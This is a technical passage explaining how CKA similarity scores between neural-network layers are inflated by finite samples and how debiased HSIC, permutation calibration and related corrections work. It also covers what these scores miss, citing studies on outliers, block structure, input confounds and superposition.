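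On film reviews, this raised the correlation with accuracy differences from −0.06 to 0.43 for BERT and from 0.48 to 0.58 for SmolLM2. The correlation with output differences rose from 0.52 to 0.66 for SmolLM2 but fell from 0.48 to 0.40 for BERT. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, the correlation with accuracy differences fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Layers spread over the whole network worked best for accuracy and the deepest layers worked best for individual outputs, so some of the gain may come from having more settings to choose from.

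Khandait and Gerken also tried the hardest language tests from Ding and colleagues, in which both seeds vary. The rank correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. These are the best results in their comparison, but they leave most of the variation in accuracy unexplained.

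## How much of a CKA score comes from having too few inputs?

Two unrelated layers should have a CKA of 0, but plug-in CKA, the score computed directly from the sample formula, is practically always positive. It can be close to 1 when the layers are wide and the inputs are few. For two activation matrices of 4,096 neurons each, filled with independent random numbers, linear CKA is about 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 0.29 with 10,000. The average score of two unrelated representations is called the null baseline.

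The four-input example also has a high baseline. X and Y have a linear CKA of 0.86. Shuffling the rows of Y but not X destroys the pairing between them. Of the 24 possible orders of Y's rows, 8 keep the opposite corners of the figure together and give 0.86 again, and the other 16 give 0.43. The average is 0.57, so with only four inputs a score of 0.86 is weak evidence that two networks arrange the inputs alike.

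### Where the baseline comes from

The baseline comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix, where each input is compared with itself. In the random layers with 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, each entry of K is a sum of 4,096 products. On the diagonal, the products are squares with an average of 1, so each entry is about 4,096. Off the diagonal, positive and negative products mostly cancel, leaving entries of about √4,096 = 64 in size.

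K has 1,000 entries on the diagonal and 999,000 off it, but the diagonal makes up 80% of the sum of squares. The other network's matrix, L, has the same large diagonal. When we multiply matching entries of K and L and add up the products, the off-diagonal products cancel because the two networks are unrelated, while the diagonal products are all large and positive. CKA therefore comes out at about 0.80, the diagonal's share of the sum of squares.

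In general, for independent Gaussian activations of equal variance, ⟨K, L⟩ averages np² and ‖K‖² averages np(p + n + 1), so

null baseline ≈ p / (p + n + 1).

Centering reduces the effective number of inputs by one, so n + 1 becomes n, which makes little difference. For layers of different widths p₁ and p₂, the baseline is the geometric mean of their separate baselines, √(p₁p₂ / ((p₁ + n + 1)(p₂ + n + 1))). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, take this formula from earlier work on the RV coefficient, which is the same as linear CKA.

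| Width p | 1,000 inputs | 10,000 inputs | 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 16,384 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.14 |

Keeping the baseline below 0.05 takes about 19 inputs per neuron, or 78,000 inputs for a width of 4,096.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from the covariances between neurons. Two unrelated neurons with variance 1 have a true covariance of 0, but the square of their covariance over n inputs averages 1/(n − 1). Linear HSIC adds up these squares over all pairs of neurons, so the errors cannot cancel, and the sum averages p₁p₂/(n − 1). The two random layers have 16.8 million pairs, so their HSIC averages 16.8 million/999, or about 16,800. The HSIC of either layer with itself is about 20,900, so their CKA is again 0.80.

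The inflation also affects layers that really are similar. Suppose each neuron in one layer shares part of its signal with a matching neuron in the other, and the true CKA is c. If b is the null baseline, the plug-in score is about

b + (1 − b)·c.

With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, the formula gives a score of 0.85 when the true CKA is 0.25 and 0.80 when it is 0. Gröger and colleagues prove that the score approaches 1 as the layers widen, whatever the true value. In Google's demo code, 100 inputs and 10 neurons gave a score of 0.558, although the true value was 0.5. The formula gives 0.545, which accounts for most of the excess.

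### Effective dimension instead of width

Real layers do not vary equally in all directions, and for them the participation ratio γ takes the place of the width. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal directions, then

γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The effective dimension γ depends on how evenly the dimensions share the variance. Four equal directions have γ = 4, while two directions with 90% and 10% of the variance have γ = 1.22. Repeating the calculation for n inputs and Gaussian activations with unequal variances gives a baseline of γ/(γ + n + 1).

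A layer of 768 neurons whose variances fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on has γ ≈ 32, so its baseline with 1,000 inputs is 0.03. If the variances were equal, the baseline would be 0.43. We therefore can't tell from the width alone whether a published score is inflated.

We can calculate the average plug-in CKA over all possible shuffles exactly, without shuffling or knowing the true covariance. We first compute a participation ratio for each centered Gram matrix, which is its squared trace divided by its squared norm. The average is the geometric mean of the two ratios divided by n − 1. In the four-input example, K has a ratio of 16/8 = 2 and L has 100/68 = 1.47. Their geometric mean is 1.71, and dividing by 3 gives 0.57, the average over the 24 orders. The ratios must be computed from the sample, because they can differ greatly from the true ones. For the random layers of 4,096 neurons, the true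 participation ratio is 4,096, but the ratio computed from 1,000 inputs is about 800.

The rule holds for any kernel. With a Gaussian kernel, both participation ratios approach n − 1 as the bandwidth shrinks, which is why CKA approaches 1 for almost any two layers.

### Random matrices and shuffled brain data

Murphy and colleagues measured the effect on random data and then on brain recordings. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had the same number of inputs and between 10 and 250,000 features. Plug-in CKA rose steadily with the number of features. The formula above gives 0.07 for 10 features and 0.71 for 250,000. The fixed width of the first matrix keeps the score from rising further. Debiased CKA, which corrects for the finite number of inputs, stayed near zero throughout.

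The brain data came from people looking at photographs of objects. Murphy and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings from three participants for 720 images, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which measure the brain's magnetic fields, from three others for 1,854 images. Two image networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, processed the same images. For each layer, the researchers compared the network's activations with the real recordings, with recordings whose rows they had shuffled, and with random numbers.

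Plug-in CKA was high even for random numbers. In both networks, it rose from layer to layer with the real recordings and with the shuffled ones, so the rise alone doesn't show that later layers are more like the brain. The real fMRI recordings scored only slightly higher than their shuffled versions, and the real MEG recordings scored no higher. Debiased CKA was zero for random data, shuffled data and the real MEG data, and slightly positive for the real fMRI data.

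Murphy and colleagues conclude that plug-in CKA responds partly to the general structure of brain recordings and partly to the images. The shuffling rule explains the response to general structure, because a shuffled score depends only on the participation ratios of the two representations. A layer can therefore score higher because its activations spread over more dimensions. Debiased CKA had been available since 2019, but Murphy and colleagues note that papers kept using the plug-in version.

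### The corrected estimator

Song, Smola and colleagues derived an HSIC estimator in 2012 that is exactly right on average. Its principle is never to use the same input twice in one product. Let K̊ and L̊ be the uncentered Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and let 1 be a column of n ones. Then

HSICᵤ = [ tr(K̊L̊) + (1ᵀK̊1)(1ᵀL̊1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2·(1ᵀK̊L̊1) / (n − 2) ] / (n(n − 3)).

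The three terms in the bracket correspond to the three terms in the definition of HSIC. The trace adds up the products of matching entries, so it compares the two similarities of each pair of inputs. The middle term multiplies the sum of all entries of K̊ by the sum of all entries of L̊. The last term multiplies each input's row sum in K̊ by its row sum in L̊. The last two terms do the centering. Some of their products contain an input twice, and the divisors n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 compensate for this exactly.

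For X and Y in the four-input example, the trace is 2·1 + 2·4 = 10. The entries sum to −4 for X and −10 for Y, so the middle term is 40/6 = 6.67. The row sums are −1, −1, −1, −1 for X and −1, −1, −4, −4 for Y. Their products sum to 10, so the last term is 2·10/2 = 10. The bracket is 10 + 6.67 − 10 = 6.67, and dividing by 4 gives an HSIC of 1.67. The same steps give 0.67 for X with itself and 4.17 for Y with itself.

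Debiased CKA puts these three numbers into the usual ratio, 1.67/√(0.67 · 4.17) = 1.00. The 16 shuffles that previously gave 0.43 now give −0.5, and the other 8 give 1. The average over all 24 orders is exactly 0, so the correction has removed the baseline but not the noise. With four inputs the score can take only two values, and it is 1 for X and Y even though their shapes differ.

Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1, and a small negative score means that the two representations are slightly less similar than expected by chance. For unrelated Gaussian representations, scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about √2/n, which is 0.014 for 100 inputs and 0.0014 for 1,000. Setting negative scores to zero would reintroduce a small upward bias in any average over many layer pairs.

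### Computing it in minibatches

The Gram matrix of 100,000 inputs has 10 billion entries and takes up 80 gigabytes in double precision. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2021) avoided storing it by splitting the inputs into minibatches. They computed the corrected HSIC estimates within each batch, averaged each of the three over the batches, and only then formed the ratio:

```
hsic_u(K, L):                  # n by n, not centered
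    set the diagonals of K and L to zero
    a = sum(K * L)
    b = sum(K) * sum(L) / ((n - 1) * (n - 2))
    c = 2 * dot(row_sums(K), row_sums(L)) / (n - 2)
    return (a + b - c) / (n * (n - 3))

minibatch_cka(batches):
    kl = kk = ll = 0
    for each batch:
        K, L = Gram matrices of the two layers for this batch
        kl += hsic_u(K, L)
        kk += hsic_u(K, K)
        ll += hsic_u(L, L)
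    return kl / sqrt(kk * ll)
```

Because each HSIC estimate is unbiased at any batch size, the final score does not drift as the batch size changes. Averaging plug-in CKA over batches does not remove the inflation caused by small batches. For two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons, batches of 256 inputs give a score of 0.94 no matter how many batches we average, although all 10,000 inputs together would give 0.29.

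Minibatch CKA leaves out pairs of inputs that fall into different batches. With 10,000 inputs in batches of 256, only 2.5% of the pairs remain, and the score's random scatter around zero is about six times as large as with the full Gram matrices. This scatter is 0.0009, which is still negligible for most purposes.

A CKA score computed from three unbiased HSIC estimates is still biased, because division and square roots do not preserve averages. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that this bias is much smaller than the other errors they studied. The bias shrinks as 1/N if we average each HSIC estimate over N independent trials before dividing.

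### Too few neurons lower the score

Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. Chun and colleagues show that this makes debiased CKA too low, and that the score can be close to zero even when the two full populations represent the inputs identically.

The cause is again a quantity that meets itself. Suppose we record two different sets of neurons from the same population. Each set gives a noisy version of the same Gram matrix, and the noise in one is unrelated to the noise in the other. The HSIC between the two sets is therefore right on average. The HSIC of a set with itself includes the products of each neuron with itself, which are always positive, so the denominator of CKA is too large. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons and γ₁ and γ₂ the participation ratios of the full populations, debiased CKA is on average the true CKA multiplied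 by about

1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) · (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) ).

With γ = 300 and 200 recorded neurons on each side, both brackets are 2.495 and the factor is 0.40. The factor would be 0.14 with 50 neurons on each side and 0.77 with 1,000, but using more inputs would not raise it.

The remedy is to leave out the products of each neuron with itself. The corrected self-HSIC is the average of HSICᵤ over all pairs of different neurons, each treated as a layer of width one. We can compute it without going through every pair by subtracting the contributions of single neurons from the ordinary HSICᵤ. The HSIC between two separate sets of neurons needs no change.

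Chun and colleagues tested this on two simulated populations of neurons, in which each neuron computed a random weighted sum of a 300-dimensional input. The weights had the same distribution in both populations, so the true CKA was 1. The existing debiased score followed the formula, while the new estimator recovered 1 even with few neurons. They then applied the new estimator to recordings from three visual areas in two monkeys, with about 1,000 electrodes in each animal.

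Whether to make this correction for artificial networks depends on what the neurons stand for. Chun and colleagues treat two sets of random weighted sums as perfectly similar because, with unlimited neurons, both sets would give the same Gram matrix. Gröger and colleagues apply two independent random networks to the same inputs, which is almost the same construction, but treat the representations as unrelated. They find that their calibrated CKA stays at zero. For linear networks, this result is hard to reconcile with the formula unless the inputs had far more dimensions than the layers had neurons.

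*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows the same ambiguity in pure noise. For two independent layers of random numbers, each with p neurons and n inputs, plug-in CKA goes to 0 as n grows with p fixed, and to 1 as p grows with n fixed. If both grow in proportion, it settles at p/(p + n). So the 0.80 for 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs should be 0 if the question is about those particular neurons, and 1 if they are a sample from two unlimited populations. In a trained network we can observe every neuron of a layer, and the question is usually about that layer, so correcting for the limited number of inputs is enough.

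### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Many similarity measures have no corrected formula. Gröger and colleagues propose a method that works for any of them, based on the same shuffling as the kernel independence test. First compute the score for the correctly paired inputs. Then shuffle the rows of one activation matrix and compute the score again, 200 times. Sort all 201 scores, including the original one, and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold τ. If the true pairing means nothing, the original score exceeds τ at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

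max( (score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

A perfect score remains 1, and anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. For the layers with 4,096 neurons, 1,000 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, the plug-in score is 0.853. The shuffled scores lie within about 0.001 of 0.804, so the calibrated score is (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804) = 0.25. The rescaling inverts the formula b + (1 − b)·c, with τ in place of b.

The method also gives a p-value, the share of the 201 scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. The smallest possible p-value is 1/201 ≈ 0.005. The p-value measures the evidence that the representations are similar at all, not how similar they are, so with many inputs even a tiny similarity gets the smallest possible p-value.

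Shuffling takes little compute for CKA because it only reorders the rows and columns of one centered Gram matrix. On a graphics card from 2017, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

Gröger and colleagues tested the calibration on synthetic data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions, drawn from normal distributions and from two with heavier tails. For unrelated representations, raw scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false alarm rate stayed at or below 5%. The method detected a shared signal more often as the signal grew stronger. As the researchers added more noise to a fixed signal, raw scores leveled off at 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores fell to nearly zero. Calibrated CKA also agreed closely with debiased CKA, which is a good check because the two methods remove the baseline differently.

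The paper tested other ways of using the shuffled scores. Subtracting their mean worked, as did rescaling by the mean instead of the threshold. Dividing by their standard deviation was less reliable, because the distribution of a bounded score can be skewed. Thresholds stabilized after about 50 shuffles and calibrated scores after 100 to 200, so the paper recommends at least 200 shuffles.

On real networks, the correction grew with width, as it should. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 images to compare image models of different sizes within two families, DINOv2 and AugReg. The threshold had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined width of the two layers being compared.

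The guarantee requires the inputs to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the rows would be equally likely if there were no real relationship between the representations. Tokens from the same document violate this condition. If 10,000 rows come from 100 documents, both networks can represent tokens from the same document similarly, and shuffling all the rows destroys this shared structure along with any finer similarity. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles in such cases. Shuffling whole documents keeps each document's tokens together, while shuffling only within documents tests whether the representations are similar beyond the document level.

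### Taking the best of many layers

Researchers often compute CKA for every pair of layers and report the highest score. This also biases the result upward, because the largest of many chance scores is higher than their average. Gröger and colleagues prove that, if the chance scores have a typical spread σ, the average maximum over m pairs exceeds the baseline by at most 3σ√(ln m), even if the pairs are not independent. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so this excess can grow with depth.

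A permutation test can correct for picking the highest score from many layer comparisons. Each round applies one random shuffle of the inputs to every layer of the second model, computes the whole grid of scores and records the maximum. The maxima from 200 rounds give a threshold for the highest observed score. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighboring layers, and that similarity reduces the effective number of separate comparisons.

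Gröger and colleagues compared unrelated synthetic models of 2 to 128 layers and found that the highest raw score across pairs of layers rose with depth. It still rose when they calibrated each pair separately before taking the maximum. The result stayed stable only when they used a threshold calibrated for the maximum itself. When they applied both corrections to real models, most of the apparent rise in CKA with model size disappeared. Others had interpreted that rise as convergence.

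Depth probably affects CKA less than width does. If the chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest score among all layer pairs would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for two 12-layer models and 3.5 for two 48-layer models. With debiased CKA, these gaps are 0.04 and 0.05 for 100 inputs, and a tenth of that for 1,000. By comparison, the effect of width can be 0.8.

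### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Xiong and colleagues prove that no correction can make CKA exactly right on average when it is computed from a sample of neurons. Suppose every neuron in one population responds to the inputs with the same pattern A, while in the other population a share r of the neurons respond with A and the rest with an unrelated pattern B. The true CKA is r/√(2r² − 2r + 1).

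An experimenter who records N neurons from the second population learns about r only from how many of them show pattern A. The probability of each count is a polynomial in r, so the average of any estimator is also a polynomial in r. The true CKA is not a polynomial, so no estimator's average can match it throughout any range of r.

The difficulty lies in the division, and Xiong and colleagues study a measure without one. The squared centered kernel distance is

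CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2·HSIC(K, L),

the squared distance between the two centered kernels, where CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. With the values of linear HSIC in the four-input example it is 0.89 + 7.56 − 2 · 2.22 = 4.0. Xiong and colleagues also divide each Gram matrix by the number of neurons, so that wider layers do not automatically have larger kernels. Replacing the three terms by their corrected versions gives an unbiased estimate, because sums preserve averages.

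They also bound its variance. Let ε = 1/n + 1/p₁ + 1/p₂, where n is the number of inputs and p₁ and p₂ are the numbers of sampled neurons. The variance is at most

C · (CKD²·ε + ε²),

where C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can be. The dimension of the inputs does not appear, and for responses with fixed limits it does not enter through C either. This is unusual. Estimating how a single neuron responds across all possible images takes a number of images that grows exponentially with their dimension. The first term also vanishes as the two representations become identical, so small distances are easier to estimate than large ones.

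The constant in the proof is as large as 65,536, so the bound shows how the error shrinks but is too loose to use as an error bar. Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the variance by resampling inputs and neurons, or by a shuffling test if the distance is near zero. Resampling with replacement pushes the HSIC values up, because two copies of the same input act like an entry on the diagonal of the kernel matrix.

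The bound also suggests how to divide limited recording capacity between neurons and inputs. Recording 100 neurons per system for 10,000 images produces as much data as recording 1,000 neurons for 1,000 images, but ε is 0.020 in the first design and 0.003 in the second. In simulations with random networks, in trained image networks and in monkey recordings, the variance fell as predicted, and adding only inputs or only neurons eventually stopped reducing it. The variance of CKA showed no such regular pattern in the same experiments.

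Centered kernel distance, like raw HSIC, depends on the scale of the activations, and Xiong and colleagues do not recommend it over CKA in general.

### A procedure for practice

1. Decide whether the neurons are the whole object of interest or a sample. For a layer of a trained network, correct for the inputs only. For recordings from a brain, use the estimator that also corrects for the neurons.
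2. Choose inputs that are independent of one another, such as one token per document. If that is impossible, keep a record of which rows belong together.
3. Compute debiased CKA with the corrected HSIC. If the Gram matrices don't fit in memory, average the three HSIC values over minibatches before dividing.
4. Shuffle the inputs of one network at least 200 times and recompute the score each time, moving whole groups if the rows belong together. The average should be close to zero for debiased CKA. For plug-in CKA it shows the baseline.
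5. If the result is a maximum over layers, apply each shuffle to all layers and compare the observed maximum with the shuffled maxima.
6. Repeat the calculation on several random halves of the inputs, drawn without replacement. Debiased scores should vary without a trend. A plug-in score that rises when the number of inputs falls consists partly of baseline.
7. Report the number of inputs, the width of each layer, the estimator and the average shuffled score. For a published plug-in score without a shuffled control, p/(p + n + 1) gives the baseline for equal variances, and real layers usually lie below it.

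## Which changes to a representation move CKA, and which does it miss?

Debiased CKA corrects for having too few inputs, but it still weights each pair of principal directions by the product of their variances. Adding a lot of variance in one direction can therefore bring the score close to zero, even if no later layer uses that direction. Changes confined to low-variance directions barely affect the score, which is why Ding and colleagues had to delete 97% of a layer's directions before CKA detected the loss.

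### Moving a subset of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared a representation with an altered copy of itself. Let X be a centered activation matrix, and let S be a set containing a share ρ of the inputs. In the copy, the vectors in S stay where they are, and every other vector moves a distance c in the same direction v. As c grows, the linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

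ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √γ,

where m is the mean of the vectors in S, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the vectors in X, and γ is the participation ratio of X. The direction v does not appear in the limit.

Their proof expands the sums over pairs of inputs and keeps the highest powers of c. The Gram matrix gives a shorter route. Let a be a column with 1 for each moved input and 0 for the others, minus its mean. The centered copy is X + c·avᵀ, and its Gram matrix is

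XXᵀ + c(Xvaᵀ + avᵀXᵀ) + c²aaᵀ.

For large c the last term swamps the others. CKA ignores overall scale, so the limit is the centered alignment of XXᵀ with aaᵀ, a matrix that records only which inputs moved. It is the same quantity as the alignment of a kernel with labels, where the labels are "moved" and "not moved":

aᵀXXᵀa / (‖a‖² · ‖XXᵀ‖).

Because X is centered, the moved vectors sum to −nρm, so the numerator is n²ρ²‖m‖². In the denominator, ‖a‖² = nρ(1 − ρ) and ‖XXᵀ‖ = n·E‖x‖²/√γ. Substituting these gives the formula.

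If half the points move, the squared length of the unmoved half's mean is 5% of the average squared length, and the participation ratio is 10, then the limit is 1 · 0.05 · √10 ≈ 0.16.

In the four-input example, moving two opposite corners of the square gives a limit of 0, and moving two neighboring corners gives 0.71. The neighboring corners lie on one side of the square, so X already partly separated them from the other two.

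Moving a single input can have the same effect. The formula gives the same value whether S is the set that moves or the set that stays, so for one moved input out of 10,000 we can set ρ = 1/10,000. If that input had a typical length and γ is 10, the limit is √10/9,999 ≈ 0.0003.

The limit does not tell us how far the points have to move. If the moved inputs are a random subset and v is a direction in which the inputs did not vary before, CKA is approximately

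1/√(1 + t²), with t = c²ρ(1 − ρ)√γ / E‖x‖².

The next table gives the distances for γ = 10, in multiples of the root-mean-square length of the vectors.

| Share of inputs moved | Distance at which CKA is 0.71 | Distance at which CKA is 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 56 | 177 |
| 1% | 5.7 | 18 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 3.5 |

A single outlier has to be extreme to move CKA, but a group containing 1% of the inputs only has to lie several times farther from the mean than a typical input.

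Debiased CKA stays at exactly 1 when a lone outlier moves any distance c in a direction in which the other inputs do not vary. The outlier's similarities to the other inputs all change by the same amount, which centering removes. Its similarity to itself grows as c², but this is a diagonal entry, which the corrected HSIC leaves out. If two inputs move together, their similarity to each other also grows as c². This entry is off the diagonal, so debiasing no longer prevents CKA from dropping.

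### When the next layer is unaffected

A linear classifier with weights w assigns a class according to whether wᵀx exceeds a threshold. If v is at right angles to w, then wᵀ(x + cv) = wᵀx, so the prediction and its margin stay the same for any c. With ten classes and 64 neurons, at least 54 independent directions are at right angles to all ten weight vectors.

Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a second cube offset by 1.1 along one axis. They then moved the second cube in a random direction, which left all distances within each cube unchanged. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11. CKA with a Gaussian kernel also fell, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, where each point is similar to almost nothing but itself.

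Next they used the activations of a nine-layer image network for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They found the boundaries that best separated the classes, with about 91% accuracy, and moved one class in a direction that did not cross them. CKA between the original and changed activations dropped quickly to 0, although a single linear classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both. A single image had to be moved much farther to have this effect. The drops in CKA reflect a real change in geometry, because the distances between the moved points and the others changed.

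### Networks retrained to a chosen CKA map

A CKA map is a grid of CKA scores for every pair of layers. Researchers use these maps to compare architectures, so Davari and colleagues tried to change a network's map without changing its behavior. They continued training the network both to reproduce its original outputs and to match a target map. Whenever validation accuracy fell too far, the procedure reduced the weight on matching the map.

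The original network was 85.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. It was 85.4% accurate after training to make the first and last layers similar, 85.5% after training to make all layers similar, and 85.4% after training to make all layers dissimilar. Networks trained to produce CKA maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a sword, and a bow and arrow were 85.3% to 85.7% accurate. On corrupted images, the original network was 66.0% accurate, and the networks with all layers similar or all layers dissimilar were within half a percentage point of that.

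Some changes reduce accuracy more. Making all the blocks of a vision transformer dissimilar lowered its accuracy from 88.7% to 85.2%. With a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth was 0.4 times the median distance, the same target lowered the image network's accuracy to 81.7%.

The researchers did not tell the network how to match the CKA map. A plot of the last hidden layer of the network trained to make all layers similar showed that part of one class had moved far away from everything else, as in the theorem. The researchers computed these maps with the debiased HSIC, so debiasing does not prevent the manipulation.

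Davari and colleagues say they do not mean to cast doubt on linear CKA or recent work that uses it, and that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. They advise the most caution when the training procedure is unknown, as with many downloaded models. Ordinary training does not optimize a CKA map, so the experiment shows only that a map doesn't determine behavior. Large displacements can arise without such an objective, and image networks provide an example.

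### Blocks in the maps of large networks

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed CKA maps for image networks of many sizes. In very wide or deep networks, many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations, which appeared as a bright square on the map. Smaller networks also produced this square when trained on less data, so it depends on a network's capacity relative to its training set.

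Inside the block, the first principal direction accounted for most of the variance. CKA then reduces to the squared cosine between the two layers' first principal directions, which were nearly the same throughout the block. Removing that direction nearly eliminated the block. The direction differed between networks, so blocks from two random seeds were dissimilar. Deleting some of a block's layers hardly affected accuracy.

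In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) later traced the direction to a small group of images. Most images lay close together along it, but a few lay orders of magnitude farther out than the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. A plain blue image produced even larger activations in the first network, but a plain white image did not.

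When they then removed the 10% most dominant images from the comparison, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined. In one of them, removing 1% was enough. The networks had not changed, so whether the block appeared depended on which images the researchers used to compute CKA.

Randomly altering the colors of the training images also weakened the block, and penalizing any layer whose first principal direction held more than 20% of the variance eliminated it without reducing accuracy. Other kernels responded to the dominant images too, but the linear kernel gave the strongest blocks. All of this work used debiased HSIC, which cannot remove a block because the dominant images are similar to one another, not just to themselves.

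The experiments covered large networks trained on small data sets, so they do not show how common such blocks are elsewhere. In language models, a few activation dimensions of very large magnitude may have a similar effect. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) attributes a CKA of under 0.02 between two trained models to such dimensions.

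### Similarity that comes from the inputs

CKA can also be high between networks that have learned different things. Davari and colleagues compared three networks with the same architecture: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorize random labels, and one left untrained. The first layers of the normal network had high CKA with the first layers of the other two. Yet the filters in those layers looked very different, and classifiers trained on the layers' activations did not perform equally well.

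Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, attribute such scores to similarities among the input images. Two images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of any network, trained or not. The networks' Gram matrices therefore resemble the Gram matrix of the raw images, and so resemble one another.

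One example compares the first layer of ResNet-18 in two pairs of networks. The first pair was a network trained on the ImageNet photo collection and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The second was two copies of the ImageNet network with so much noise added to the weights that they were effectively random. Linear CKA was 0.95 for the trained pair and 0.99 for the random pair.

To correct for this, they compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs and find the multiple of K₀ that best fits each network's Gram matrix. They subtract that multiple, discard any negative eigenvalues so that the remainder is a valid kernel matrix, and apply CKA to the two remainders. The scores became 0.72 for the trained pair and 0.43 for the random pair.

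CKA can be close to 1 even when two networks share only the similarity structure of their inputs. Suppose each network's centered Gram matrix is the centered Gram matrix of the inputs, scaled to norm 1, plus a part of norm 0.1 that is unrelated to the inputs and to the other network. CKA is then 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. Subtracting the shared part from both matrices would lower the score to 0.

The correction made it easier to distinguish trained networks from random ones, but only in the early blocks. Cui and colleagues compared 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the ImageNet network and counted how many pairs scored significantly above random pairs. In the fourth of eight blocks, none did with plug-in CKA when the random networks came from added noise, and 28% did when they came from shuffled weights. With the corrected score, all of them did in both cases. From the fifth block on, no more than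 4% did with either score.

For a multilingual language model fine-tuned on four languages, ordinary CKA before and after fine-tuning had a rank correlation of −0.36 with a separate measure of how similar each language's data was to English. With the corrected version of CKA, the correlation was 0.92. The correction made little difference when predicting which image networks would have similar accuracy on corrupted images, raising the correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

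The correction assumes that input similarity simply adds to whatever else the layer represents. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail in deeper layers. The correction also changes what the score measures. Two random networks that preserve the similarities between images arrange those images alike, so 0.99 is a reasonable CKA score for them. The corrected score is better for finding out what training added.

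In the paper, dCKA stands for deconfounded CKA, not debiased CKA. Murphy and colleagues showed that debiasing brings the score for independent random data down to zero, but two random networks that process the same images are not independent. Because the example above uses only 20 images, part of the 0.99 may be small-sample bias. More images would remove that part but not the similarity that comes from the pixels. In the experiment by Davari and colleagues, the early-layer scores were high even with the corrected HSIC.

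### Agreement on broad categories

Categories can dominate a CKA score in the same way. Re-Align (2026), a workshop on comparing representations, ran a challenge with two tracks, both scored with CKA. One track asked for the 20 vision models with the most similar representations, and the other asked for 1,000 images on which the models differed most.

The winning entry in both tracks, *Dogs aren't Cars*, argues that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that categories dominate whenever the images span many of them. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* explains that images of dogs, cars and furniture form blocks in the Gram matrix that centering doesn't remove. All of the roughly 141 models separate these categories, so they all have similar blocks. The entry therefore used only images of dog breeds, rather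 than strange or varied images, to make the models' representations differ.

Suppose two networks place ten equally common categories identically but arrange the images within each category in unrelated ways. Half of each network's variance is between categories, spread equally over nine directions, and half is within categories, spread equally over 100 directions. The squared variances sum to 0.25/9 ≈ 0.028 between categories and 0.25/100 = 0.0025 within them. With many images, CKA is 0.028/(0.028 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.92. With images from only one category, CKA would be about 0.

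Half of the variance thus contributes almost nothing to the score because it is spread over many directions. Debiasing would leave the 0.92 unchanged, since the networks' representations of the categories really are similar. Shuffling one network's images within each category would show how much of the score comes from the categories alone, and in this example it would again give 0.92.

In the other track, the most similar models were the ones with the lowest capacity. *Dogs aren't Cars* suggests that they had no room to represent anything beyond what the task requires. The result does not hold for every comparison. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA between image networks was about the same within a class as across all classes. But the networks they compared were much more alike than the models in the 2026 challenge.

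### More features than neurons

Two networks can also encode the same information and still get a low CKA score. The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer can represent more features (properties of the input, such as the presence of fur) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, worked out what this does to CKA. Let z be the list of f feature values for an input and let the activations of p neurons be Az, where A is a p-by-f matrix. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, linear CKA between two networks with matrices A and B approaches, with many inputs,

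⟨AᵀA, BᵀB⟩ / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖).

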